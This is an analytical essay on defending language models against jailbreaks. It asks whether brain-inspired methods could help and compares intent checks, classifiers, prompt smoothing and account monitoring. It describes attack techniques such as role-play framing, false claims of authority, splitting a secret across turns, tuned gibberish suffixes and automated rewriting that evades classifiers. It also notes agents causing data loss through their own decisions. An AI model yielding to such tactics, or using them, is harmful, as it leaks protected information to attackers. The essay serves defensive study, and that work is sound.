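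In *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025) used brain recordings from six people watching the sitcom *Friends* to train an audio-video model. The model learned to predict activity in the superior temporal sulcus, a region that helps people read others' intentions. It became better at detecting sarcasm in sitcoms, even with all *Friends* clips removed, and beat a version trained on the same episodes without brain data. It did not improve at recognizing emotion or sentiment in videos of people talking to a camera.

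Detecting sarcasm is the closest the brain-trained models come to detecting insincerity, since sarcastic speakers don't mean their words literally. But unlike manipulators, sarcastic speakers want the listener to notice. The benefit also didn't carry over from sitcoms to ordinary speakers, so there is little reason to expect one in a chat with a dishonest user.

Andric (2025), in *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, changed models' internal activity as they wrote, without changing their weights, as other researchers have done with the refusal direction. Andric's directions came from magnetic recordings of the brains of 12 people listening to stories. Steering small models along these directions changed how common their words were, or the balance between grammatical words such as "the" and words with more content. Andric had used word frequency to build the map of brain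 activity, so the strongest direction partly reflects that input. Andric didn't look for a direction related to refusal or deception.

Work on speech models has mostly aimed at predicting brain responses. *BrainWavLM* (2025) reports that a speech model trained on one person's fMRI responses also became better at predicting other people's, and *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) extends the approach to recordings from electrodes. In The Transmitter's essay *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, one of the developers of brain-tuning describes the goal as a model that scientists can study in place of a brain. One project aims at safety, but it concerns visual imagery rather than manipulation. Foresight Institute's *Ninon Lizé Masclef* describes this project as a benchmark, under construction in 2026, that would measure how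 far AI systems are from human imagination.

In 2024, Mineault and colleagues wrote that they had yet to see brain data improve a model in a way directly relevant to safety. For verbal manipulation, that is still true two years later, partly because of the models chosen. BERT fills in missing words, while GPT-2 and the basic version of Llama 3.2 1B continue a text. None of them has learned to refuse anything, so a jailbreak has no refusal to overcome. Llama 3.2 1B also comes in a chat version with safety training. A researcher could train that version on real and on shuffled brain scans, as Merlin and Toneva did with the basic one, and compare how often the same jailbreaks succeed.

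## What protects deployed language models

Nobody has yet used brain recordings to protect a chatbot from jailbreaks, so developers rely on other defenses. How well those defenses need to work depends partly on which attacks people use outside the laboratory.

### Which attacks happen in practice

Real attackers seem to make little use of imperceptible perturbations. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two reports for the term "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In slides about the work, Apruzzese said the search had produced no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples.

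The team also studied a commercial phishing detector that uses image classifiers to recognize company logos. They looked through about 4,600 web pages for which the detector's result had been uncertain and picked out 100 that might have been adversarial examples. Scammers had made crude, visible changes to the logos and company names on these pages. Apruzzese and colleagues thought it unlikely that any of the scammers had used gradients, but couldn't rule it out. The sample would also have missed any perturbation that worked perfectly, because the detector would have misclassified the page with high confidence.

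An attacker may not need gradients. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) applied basic photo edits to pornographic images that three commercial moderation services had flagged as unsafe. The most effective one-step edit changed the verdict to "safe" for 44% of the images at Amazon, 8% at OpenAI and 6% at Google. The edits were obvious, but people could still recognize the content. Someone who posts a forbidden picture needs viewers to see what it shows and usually doesn't care whether they notice the editing.

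Jailbreaks happen outside laboratories, as the locket example shows, but there seems to be no public count of them. One reason is that many companies don't treat them as security flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) surveyed 264 AI companies and found 11 whose policies on reporting flaws mentioned jailbreaks. Only three of those accepted jailbreaks as bugs. Google said it rejected them because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and a complete fix may be impossible. People who succeed at a jailbreak also have little reason to report it, and often there is no victim to complain.

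Incident databases are therefore a poor guide to how common either attack is. The same survey found that subjects such as adversarial examples and model theft made up less than 10% of 319 reported incidents, but it warns that these databases favor newsworthy events and may miss technical attacks that companies fix quietly.

Research papers are no better as a guide to what attackers do. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogs incidents involving AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. Of 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated, 76 were prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. Of 72 incidents in real use, only two were prompt injections, and 62 involved no attacker. The agents usually caused the damage through their own bad decisions, most often by losing data. Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak because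 the user is typically the victim, but the mismatch between demonstrated attacks and real incidents is a reason not to assume that attackers favor whatever researchers publish.

### People against automated attacks

Automated attacks on image classifiers can come close to the worst case, but people long did better than automated attacks on language models. The largest comparison is *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Experienced red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, each had up to 30 minutes to get a forbidden answer through an ordinary chat window. They attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, using a test set of 240 harmful requests.

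Against three of the four defenses, human attackers had a success rate 20 to 65 percentage points higher than six automated attacks combined. Against the fourth, they succeeded 70.4% of the time, although its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. Successful jailbreaks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defense.

Human ingenuity may explain less of the gap than it seems to, because the people could hold a conversation while the automated attacks were limited to a single message. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn. Up to three people could also try each request. The models had no separate filters around them, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial chatbots. The more lasting lesson is that automated attacks can misrank defenses. The defense that people broke 70.4% of the time had held up better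 than one of its rivals under automated attack, but people broke it more often than that rival.

It is hard to know whether a defense for a language model works. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a computer-security researcher claims to be able to check any image defense in two days, but doubts that anyone knows how to do the same for a language model. Text gives an attacker fewer possible inputs than images do, so language models may be easier to defend, but developers could build a working defense without being able to show that it works.

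### What each defense assumes

| Defense | What it examines | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training on known attacks | The prompt | New attacks resemble those used in training |
| Reasoning about the rules before answering | The prompt and the model's own reasoning | The model applies the rules correctly and isn't persuaded while doing so |
| Intent check | The prompt | The text reveals what the user wants |
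| Input and output classifiers | The prompt and the answer | Harm is visible within the exchange |
| Account monitoring | A user's behavior over time | Attackers behave differently from honest users |
| Access limits | The user's identity | The company can tell who its users are |

Developers combine these defenses because each one sometimes fails. If three defenses each missed 10% of attacks, and their failures were independent, only 0.1% of attacks would get past all three. In practice the failures are probably related, since wording that gets a harmful request past the model may also get it past a classifier that reads the same text.

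### Training a model to look past the disguise

The simplest defense is more safety training. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) compares it with an intent check, in which the model writes down what the user is really asking for before answering. The models learned to do this from 100 disguised harmful requests and a larger number of harmless ones. The table gives success rates for an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. An attack counted as successful only if the judge gave the answer the highest harm score.

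| Defense | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Extra training to refuse plain harmful requests | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| Instruction to analyze the intent first | 32% | 89% | 60% |
| Training to state the intent first | 19% | 22% | 40% |

Extra training on plain requests did not help against disguised ones, which fits the idea that safety training covers too few kinds of text. The trained intent check worked best, and no attack in the study succeeded against it more than 49% of the time. It also refused fewer harmless but dangerous-sounding requests than the other defenses did.

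However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stating the intent. The intent-trained models had seen disguised requests during training, and the models with extra safety training had not, so some of the benefit may come from that exposure. The attacks were also existing methods, not ones adapted to this defense. An adaptive attacker would try to make the model write down an innocent intent, and could supply one by falsely claiming to be a nurse.

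In a broader version of the same defense, the model reasons about whether its rules allow a request before it replies. Persuasion still worked on the three reasoning models that Meincke and colleagues tested in 2026, although the models sometimes identified a persuasion tactic. The experiment didn't compare the same models with and without reasoning, so it can't show how much reasoning helped.

A method that needs fewer resources is to start every conversation with a reminder telling the model to refuse harmful requests however the user presents them. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, this lowered the jailbreak success rate by 40 percentage points on both models tested, to 10% for Mistral-7B and 5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Rewording each prompt before passing it to the model worked just as well on Llama but not at all on Mistral. Each figure comes from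 only 20 prompts and a crude automated judge, and the researchers didn't measure how many harmless requests the reminder made the models refuse.

### Filters around the model

A classifier here is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers during a conversation and blocks those that look harmful. Anthropic used such classifiers with Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reported that officials feared hostile actors could use jailbreaks to bypass the guardrails.

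According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbroken model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, so the jailbreak gave attackers little new capability. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that researchers from CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

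The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. Repairing a program and attacking it both start with finding a flaw, so requests for either can look the same. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier then gets answers only to these probably harmless requests.

Anthropic didn't publish a false-alarm rate with the announcement, but a made-up example shows why even a low rate matters. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, or roughly 50 harmless requests for every harmful one it blocked.

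The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew about, and a determined attacker will look for another. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks, including some from US and British government testers, against the company's classifiers for dangerous biology. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got through, but the strongest, an automated attack that improves by trial and error, evaded the classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful prompts, depending on the model.

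The researchers counted every exchange that the classifier didn't block, including any in which the model itself refused, so their count may exceed the number of harmful answers. The test came before Fable 5 and used different classifiers, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for that model, meaning one that works across a whole class of harmful requests. The test does show that a classifier can stop nearly all familiar attacks and still fail against an attack tuned to it, as the multi-scale ensemble did with images.

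### What a jailbroken model can still do

Developers could once take some comfort from evidence that jailbreaks make models less capable, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. A model that has to decode a cipher or keep up an elaborate role has less capacity left for the problem. In *Systematic Evaluation*, for example, only 7.1% of the seven small models' answers to obfuscated requests were fully harmful, though this may reflect caution as well as confusion.

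To measure how much jailbreaks degrade a model's performance, Zhu and colleagues gave five Claude models multiple-choice tests, mostly in biology, with and without each jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its score on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. Much of the difference came from ciphers, which the stronger models could decode and the weaker ones often couldn't. The automated attack that evaded the classifiers lowered Opus 4.6's score by 2%.

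Reasoning before an answer can therefore also help an attacker, because a jailbroken model uses the same reasoning to solve the attacker's problem. The jailbreak tax was higher on multi-step reasoning questions than on factual ones. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40%. Multiple-choice scores may therefore overstate how useful a jailbroken model would be for a long project. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to count on the tax when arguing that a model is safe.

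An attack success rate counts a trivial success and a dangerous one equally. Anthropic and several other companies have begun drafting a scale for jailbreak severity. It would consider how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. The Fable 5 jailbreak was minor by the first measure, even though it led to the model's withdrawal.

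### Watching the user

Account monitoring gives the defender something like the missing budget, because it can limit how often an attacker tries. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. With *k* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{k}$$

With 10,000 attempts, success is almost certain. If the company closes an account after ten suspicious requests, the chance falls to about 1%. But an attacker who can open 100 accounts gets 1,000 attempts and a 63% chance, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the company can recognize the same person across accounts. Anthropic says it analyzes patterns of misuse after the fact, but it does not report how many attackers this catches.

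A company that runs a chatbot can check an answer before the user sees it, compare it with earlier conversations, and close the user's account. Defenders in the standard image threat model don't have these options. They have only the image, the network and its predicted label, and they can't tell from the label alone whether it is wrong. The attacker may also know the network's weights and be able to test attacks privately.

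The contrast is partly between laboratory and practice, though. As Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, Facebook's defense against spam first checks whether a program is acting in place of a person, then whether the account is genuine, and then whether it behaves normally. The classifier that examines the picture comes last. A spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them, which makes trial and error much harder. Conversely, a language model is no longer protected by monitoring once its weights are public, because anyone can run it without an account or a filter.

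Access limits go further and restrict who may use a model at all. Anthropic initially gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the company held Mythos back for four months and turned away Chinese-controlled firms. The export controls in June showed that such limits can block more people than intended. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 in late June, after government approval, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

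The most drastic limit is to withhold a model from release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The decision suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect its current safeguards to be good enough for its next models.

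## Which brain-inspired defenses could work against jailbreaks in principle

A brain-inspired defense can help against a jailbreak only if people resist the same attack and the defense copies the faculty that makes them resist it. Engineers must also be able to build that faculty into a language model, at a point the attack has to pass through.

Small image perturbations come close to meeting all three conditions. Perturbations made with ordinary networks barely affect what people say they see, the visual system is presumably the reason, and a network can copy parts of its design. Semantic jailbreaks are a problem for each condition. People reject crude tricks but often fall for skilled ones, and when they do resist, it is unclear which faculty is responsible, though it is unlikely to be eyesight.

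### A request to try on each defense

Suppose a hotel's chatbot answers messages from guests and staff. Its instructions include the staff door code and a rule against giving it to guests. A guest asks for help with a play in which the chatbot plays a night porter who has never let a guest down. In the second scene, someone asks the porter for the staff door code. If the chatbot includes the real code in the scene, the jailbreak has worked.

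A person at the front desk would probably write the scene with a made-up code, because the play doesn't need the real one. That response is right whether or not the guest is really writing a play, so the person doesn't have to detect a lie. This makes the example an easy case for brain-inspired defenses. A chatbot can also fail by refusing to help an honest playwright at all.

### Defenses built for the eye

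Simulating the visual cortex, training on recordings from it, and developmental training all change how a network processes pixels. The hotel guest typed the request, so it never reaches the vision encoder, which is the part of the system these methods change. If the guest sent a photograph of a handwritten note instead, the encoder would process it, but a better encoder would only read the note more reliably. Blurring the picture until the note was illegible would stop the attack, but it would also make honest guests' notes illegible.

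These defenses could help if the guest attached a picture with a perturbation designed to make the chatbot comply, like the panda that Qi and colleagues used. A person would see an ordinary panda and have no reason to hand over the code. An encoder that processed the picture more as a person does might discard the perturbation. This is an inference, because researchers have tested these defenses on classifying and captioning pictures, not on jailbreaks. The attacker could also switch to a visible pattern.

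### Random edits and votes over paraphrases

Some visual defenses add random noise. *SmoothLLM* (2023) describes a counterpart for text, which randomly edits copies of a prompt and takes a vote over the model's responses. In the paper's tests, this cut the success rate of attacks using computer-tuned gibberish to almost zero. It was less reliable against an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request in fluent prose. That attack's success rate fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

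A short calculation shows why the type of attack matters. Let *p* be the probability that one altered copy still gets a forbidden answer. With seven copies, the probability that most of them do is

$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{7-k}$$

Voting amplifies the model's more likely response, so it can make a persuasive prompt succeed more often than it would without the defense. If tuned gibberish has a 10% chance of working on each edited copy, it wins the vote only 0.3% of the time, whereas a story with a 60% chance on each copy wins 71% of the time.

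The multi-scale ensemble for images compares copies of a picture at several resolutions. The nearest equivalent for text is to compare several rewordings, including a summary, which keeps the gist and loses detail much as a low-resolution copy does. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), Ji, Hou and colleagues built a defense of this kind with seven ways of rewriting a prompt, and trained a small network to choose among them. They adapted Cohen and colleagues' smoothing method for images and did not draw on the brain.

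The table gives their results for Vicuna 13B on 50 harmful requests. The attacks were prepared against the undefended model. The last column shows how often the model followed ordinary instructions, such as writing in lower case.

| Defense | Gibberish suffix succeeds | Fluent rewriting succeeds | Ordinary instructions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| Random character swaps | 0% | 46% | 18.7% |
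| Paraphrases | 12% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Summaries | 4% | 28% | 29.1% |
| Rewording chosen by the network | 2% | 20% | 44.2% |

The rewriting attack succeeded 34% of the time when run directly against the best version of the defended model, compared with 76% with no defense. So rewording stops some readable attacks. Ji and colleagues suggest that summaries work well because they can remove the fictional setting that misleads the model. But in one of their printed examples, the summary of a role-play request keeps both the fictional setting and the crime.

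The hotel request has the same problem. A summary might say that a guest wants the staff door code, and then the chatbot would refuse and the playwright would get nothing. A more faithful summary would say that a guest wants a scene in which a porter reveals the code, which leaves the jailbreak intact. Paraphrases would keep the porter too, and a few random typing errors would hardly matter.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested these defenses on this kind of prompt. They collected 100 readable jailbreaks, mostly role-play, personas and hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 public sources, and tried them on six open models. Without any defense, four of the models refused all 100. Most of the successful attacks were on the other two, Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 4.1.

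| Defense | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| Random character edits | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Votes over rewordings | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Hiding words and filling them in | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |

On average, none of the defenses made much difference. Pratap and colleagues conclude that some of them make models less safe, citing the 14-point rise on Phi-4 under random edits. But that rise may only be variation between runs or scorings. The perplexity filter (last row of the table) flagged nothing in 3,000 records, so it can't have changed any outcome, yet Phi-4's rate was 13 points lower with the filter than without it. Rerunning or rescoring the prompts can evidently move one model's result by that much.

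The two studies' results on rewording conflict, perhaps because their attacks differ. Ji and colleagues used prompts that automated searches had tuned to particular models. Such prompts may barely work, so rewording could easily break them. A jailbreak that circulates on public forums has probably already survived many users' changes. The attackers in the 2026 study did not try to adapt to the defenses, so an attacker who knows the defenses should do at least as well.

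Some gibberish suffixes apparently work as garbled versions of a semantic jailbreak. Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 prompts that ended in such suffixes, and 83 of the suffixes came out as recognizable instructions, such as to adopt a role or answer in a certain format. When people were shown one of the model's answers and two of these paraphrases, they picked the paraphrase that belonged to the answer 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Random edits break a suffix's exact wording, but an attacker who learned what it meant to the model could write the same thing in plain English.

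### Feedback, rereading and deliberation

Networks that imitate the visual cortex's feedback use an estimate of the whole image to correct its details. A similar defense for text hides about 30% of the prompt and has the model restore the missing words from the rest.

Predicting missing words from context might remove a string of gibberish, because gibberish doesn't fit its surroundings. But every detail in a good role-play prompt fits the story, so the model would restore whatever was removed. Given most of the hotel request, for example, a language model could easily guess the missing words in the scene about a porter and a door.

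People also reconsider a message that seems odd, and a language model can do the same by writing out reasoning before it answers. This only loosely resembles cortical feedback, which takes a fraction of a second and adjusts what a person sees, whereas written reasoning gives the model more text to read. More time alone doesn't seem to protect people, since longer viewing didn't help them against the stronger image perturbations.

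What the model checks for on the second reading matters more. Yeo and colleagues describe their intent check as a targeted "reread". To create the training examples, they gave another language model a disguised request and the plain request behind it, and had it explain how the first leads to the second. Their own model then learned to produce this explanation from the disguised request alone.

One test used DeepInception, a role-play attack that sets the request inside layers of fiction. With no defense, the attack succeeded 49% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, 63% on Qwen2.5 7B and 86% on GPT-4.1 mini. Defensive training lowered these rates to 0%, 6% and 0%. Without that training, instructing the models to analyze the intent first brought all three rates to 0%. But DeepInception uses a fixed template, and attacks that kept rewriting the request succeeded much more often.

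Another attack combined a hand-written template with an automatically tuned string. The trained check lowered the attack's success rate from 90% to 7% on Llama and from 63% to 0% on GPT-4.1 mini, but only from 99% to 49% on Qwen. Yeo and colleagues also found that models without the training became harder to jailbreak when they received the trained model's statements of intent, which suggests that the statements themselves provide some of the protection.

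In the hotel example, a useful second reading would check what the guest will know at the end of the conversation. The guest will know the code to a real door, whatever the porter says on stage. Checking only whether the scene was well written would miss this.

### Training on language and social brain data

A visual front end does not process typed requests, but training a language model on brain recordings of people reading or judging others could change how it interprets such requests. The recordings would need to capture the resistance to manipulation that the engineer wants the model to copy. Someone reading a story in a scanner is following the story and has no manipulation to resist. A model trained on that person's brain activity might follow stories better, which would not help it resist jailbreaks and could do harm.

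An experimenter could instead scan people while they decide whether to reveal a secret. Some of them would be fooled, and a model that copied their brain activity might learn to be fooled the same way. Mineault and colleagues note more generally that people rely on "heuristics and shortcuts that allow us to be manipulated", and they recommend copying selected abilities rather than the whole mind.

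Selecting the recordings of people who made the right decision solves only part of the problem, because the experimenter has to know which decision was right. An engineer with that knowledge could train the model on the correct answers directly, so the recordings would help only if they added information missing from the answers.

Brain-inspired defenses might work against jailbreaks in some cases. Mineault and colleagues suggest that brain data could be most useful where people can't easily explain or label what they are doing, such as when they judge trust, intent, malice or sycophancy. For example, a receptionist may feel uneasy about a caller before being able to say why. Training a model only on right answers can also teach it a shortcut that fails in new situations. Training it on a record of how a person reached those answers might teach it a method that still works in those situations.

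The data for this are poor so far. Policzer and colleagues wanted to use only points in the brain where other viewers' activity predicted a person's response well, with a cutoff of 0.4 from earlier work. They lowered the cutoff because some viewers had no points above 0.25 in the chosen social region. Karpov and colleagues used visual regions as a control and expected any improvement to appear in regions linked to moral reasoning and understanding other minds, but their models matched those regions no better than the visual ones. Better recordings might still help, but neither result suggests that the existing ones contain a usable signal of suspicion.

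### Abilities beyond perception

The hotel receptionist would rely on abilities that have little to do with seeing, such as working out what the guest wants. Tests of the intent check show that models can do this fairly well when the wording reveals the purpose. They can't tell what a user wants when an honest user and a liar would write the same message, as with the claim to be a nurse.

Another defense is to remember who said what. The receptionist knows that the hotel set the rule about the code and that the porter's promise came from a guest's script, so nothing the porter says in the script can change the rule. The same ability should help against many-shot prompting, because a person shown a hundred dialogues in which they supposedly complied would know that they had never said any of it.

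A language model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark which parts come from them and which from the user, but a user can write text that looks like an earlier exchange. Engineers could attach a record of origin to every token, outside the user's control, and train the model never to treat the user's text as granting permission. This defense looks like the best match for the hotel request. It needs no brain data, but it resembles a familiar idea in psychology, that people store a memory's source along with its content. It wouldn't help when the user is entitled to make the claim but lies.

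A system that remembers the whole conversation can still miss a jailbreak if it doesn't recognize where the conversation is going. Pratap and colleagues also tested jailbreaks that split a request over four turns, so that each question looked harmless, while a monitor reviewed the whole conversation after every turn. The jailbreaks succeeded in 42.1% of conversations on average, and the monitor flagged only about 12% of the successful ones. They worked even on the four models that had refused all the single-message attacks. A hotel guest could similarly ask for the first digit of the porter's code in one scene and the second in the next.

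People also become suspicious when someone seems to be manipulating them. In *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) drew on a theory of how people deceive one another and the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. They analyzed 13 kinds of jailbreak and listed 21 basic manipulations. They then trained models to look at a prompt as a whole, check anything odd for these manipulations, and decide what the user actually wants. During reinforcement learning, they gave the models extra reward for finding manipulations that weren't on the list.

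On Qwen2.5 7B, the defense cut the average success rate of four attacks not covered in training from 92% to 4%. However, the manipulations that Pu and colleagues give as examples are replacing words, translating them and reversing sentence structure, all of which disguise a request. A lie told in ordinary words is harder to detect because the text has no disguise to remove. A model that is suspicious of pressure in general may also mistrust honest people, such as a polite guest who really is in a hurry and really does have the sister he mentions.

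The remaining candidate is to give the model social values like those that stop most people from betraying a trust. Mineault and colleagues describe a proposal by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes for researchers to find the brain circuits behind social and moral instincts, edit them, and build the result into AI systems. Byrnes thinks that all human motives grow out of fairly simple, inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. These circuits guide what the rest of the brain, about 96% by his rough estimate, learns within a lifetime.

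Neuroscientists know a good deal about one such learned value in songbirds. A young bird memorizes its tutor's song, and while it practices, its dopamine neurons fire more when a note comes out better than expected and less when it comes out worse. Neuroscientists have no comparable account of honesty or loyalty in people. Human rewards also have many parts, change with age and setting, and weaken once a person has had enough, so no single formula is likely to capture them.

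Inferring values from brain activity is also difficult because models trained for different goals can fit the same recordings. A model trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted people's brain responses to podcasts equally well, so we can't tell from the recordings which goal the brain has. Mineault and colleagues add that scores for how well vision models match the brain had barely changed in six years.

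If researchers overcame all this and built a model with real sympathy for people, it might refuse to help with a massacre however the request was disguised. But it would also have more reason to help a grieving grandchild read the letters in a locket. Persuaders appeal to sympathy, loyalty and respect for experts, so a model without them would give a persuader fewer ways to manipulate it. Social values protect against manipulation only when the person or model also sees that granting the request would hurt somebody.

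### Robustness and specification

Mineault and colleagues use a distinction between robustness and specification that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2018. Robustness means that a system behaves safely when it meets unexpected or hostile inputs. Specification means deciding what the system should do and conveying it so that the system follows what people mean rather than their literal words. Mineault and colleagues count the study of sensory systems as work on robustness and the study of the brain's rewards as work on specification, and training on brain data could serve both.

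Image attacks raise almost no question about what the correct output is. Everyone agrees that a perturbed photo of a panda still shows a panda, and the only problem is to keep the network's classification from changing. Researchers could therefore copy the visual system without first settling any question about values.

The hotel chatbot can fail in either way. If it was trained never to reveal the code, even inside a story, and it reveals the code in response to the play, it isn't robust. If its developers never considered fiction, it may have no settled rule to break. The hotel also has to decide what the chatbot should do when a guest reports being trapped behind the staff door in a fire. Making the chatbot more robust won't settle that question, and might make it follow a bad rule more rigidly.

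Robustness and specification therefore need different tests. To test robustness, a researcher decides the right answer in advance and checks whether pressure changes the model's behavior. Testing specification means checking whether people would endorse the model's decisions in new cases when nobody is trying to trick it. A brain-derived value system could pass the specification test and still give way to a persistent user. A defense copied from the visual system has no bearing on the specification test.

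### Reasons to keep trying

People show that an agent can be generally helpful and still keep a secret. Receptionists, pharmacists and bank clerks do both every day, without refusing everyone whose request sounds unusual. They are sometimes fooled, but a developer would be glad to have a chatbot that made only the mistakes a careful clerk would make with the same instructions.

Evidence from inside language models also suggests a plausible use for brain data. In several open models, role-play left much of the internal signal of harm in place but weakened the decision to refuse. Such a model can already detect much of what it needs to, but detecting harm doesn't reliably lead it to refuse. People can presumably enjoy a story without giving away a real secret. Recordings of people doing this might show how the brain keeps the two apart, and a developer could train a model to do the same. This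 might take only a modest amount of training, as the intent check did.

Engineers can also choose which human traits to copy, such as the habit of tracking sources but not the tendency to obey a confident caller. The visual experiments at least show that the content of brain recordings can matter, because networks trained on shuffled recordings gained nothing.

### What "brain-inspired" adds

The main reason for doubt is that engineers developed most of the useful methods without neuroscience. Randomly editing prompts and voting over paraphrases both came from a mathematical guarantee for images. Chua and colleagues strengthened the link between harm and refusal by training on the model's own internal signals. Researchers developed the intent check after noticing that safety training had taught models little more than how to begin a refusal.

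The defense that Pu and colleagues built draws on psychology, but its results don't show that the psychology helped. On the four unfamiliar attacks, SafeDecoding, an existing method that adjusts the probabilities of the model's words as it writes, lowered the average success rate from 92% to 10%. The psychological defense lowered it to 4%, but it also used detailed worked examples and a second stage of training, either of which could explain the difference. A fair comparison would give another model the same examples without the theory of deception behind them.

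Ordinary behavior may provide more information than brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues collected estimates of about 39 bits per second for speech, 10 for many other kinds of behavior, and 7 for the best fMRI system for decoding text. By these figures, a person explaining aloud why a message seems suspicious provides more than five times as much information per second as the scanner, at a tiny fraction of the cost. The estimates come from very different tasks and don't show how much of the information is useful. Still, Mineault and colleagues agree that researchers should find a task where brain data outperform behavioral data before collecting brain data on a large scale, which would take tens or hundreds of hours per person.

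An experiment could test whether brain scans help a model resist jailbreaks. Researchers would scan people's brains as they handled honest and manipulative requests for a harmless secret, and record their decisions and spoken reasons. They would then train four copies of one safety-trained model. The first would learn from the decisions alone, the second from the decisions and reasons, the third from the decisions, reasons and scans, and the fourth from the same data as the third but with the scans shuffled. If the real scans made the model harder to jailbreak than the shuffled ones did, without making it refuse more honest requests, they would have added information that people's decisions and stated reasons lacked.

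Until then, neuroscience and psychology are more useful here as a source of ideas than of training data. Tracking who said what is a good idea, but calling it brain-inspired doesn't make it work better. The table gives a verdict for each family. "Brittle text" means a string that a computer has tuned token by token.

| Family | Image attack | Brittle text attack | Semantic jailbreak | Basis of the verdict |
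|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual front ends and visual-cortex data | Some help with small perturbations | None | None if the request is typed | Tests for images, argument for text |
| Noise, or random edits in text | Some help, often overstated by weak attacks | Strong help | Mixed, with little or no average gain on public role-play prompts | Tests |
| Multi-scale agreement, or votes over rewordings | Mostly failed under an adaptive attack | Strong help | Some help against automated rewriting, none on average against public prompts | Tests |
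| Feedback, or rereading and deliberation | Uncertain | Some help | Good against fixed role-play, weaker against repeated rewriting | Tests of engineered methods, not of brain-like feedback |
| Language and social brain data | No clear reason to help | No clear reason to help | Possible, but could copy gullibility | Argument |
| Inferring intent | None for a wrong label | Some help | Good when the text reveals the purpose, none against a lie that nobody can check | Tests, with argument for the limit |
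| Remembering who said what | None | Little | Promising for role-play and many-shot prompting | Argument |
| Suspicion of persuasion | None | Some help if the string looks odd | Good against disguises, doubtful against plain lies | Tests for disguises, argument for lies |
| Learned or innate social values | None | None directly | Could improve what the model refuses, but gives persuaders more to appeal to | Argument |
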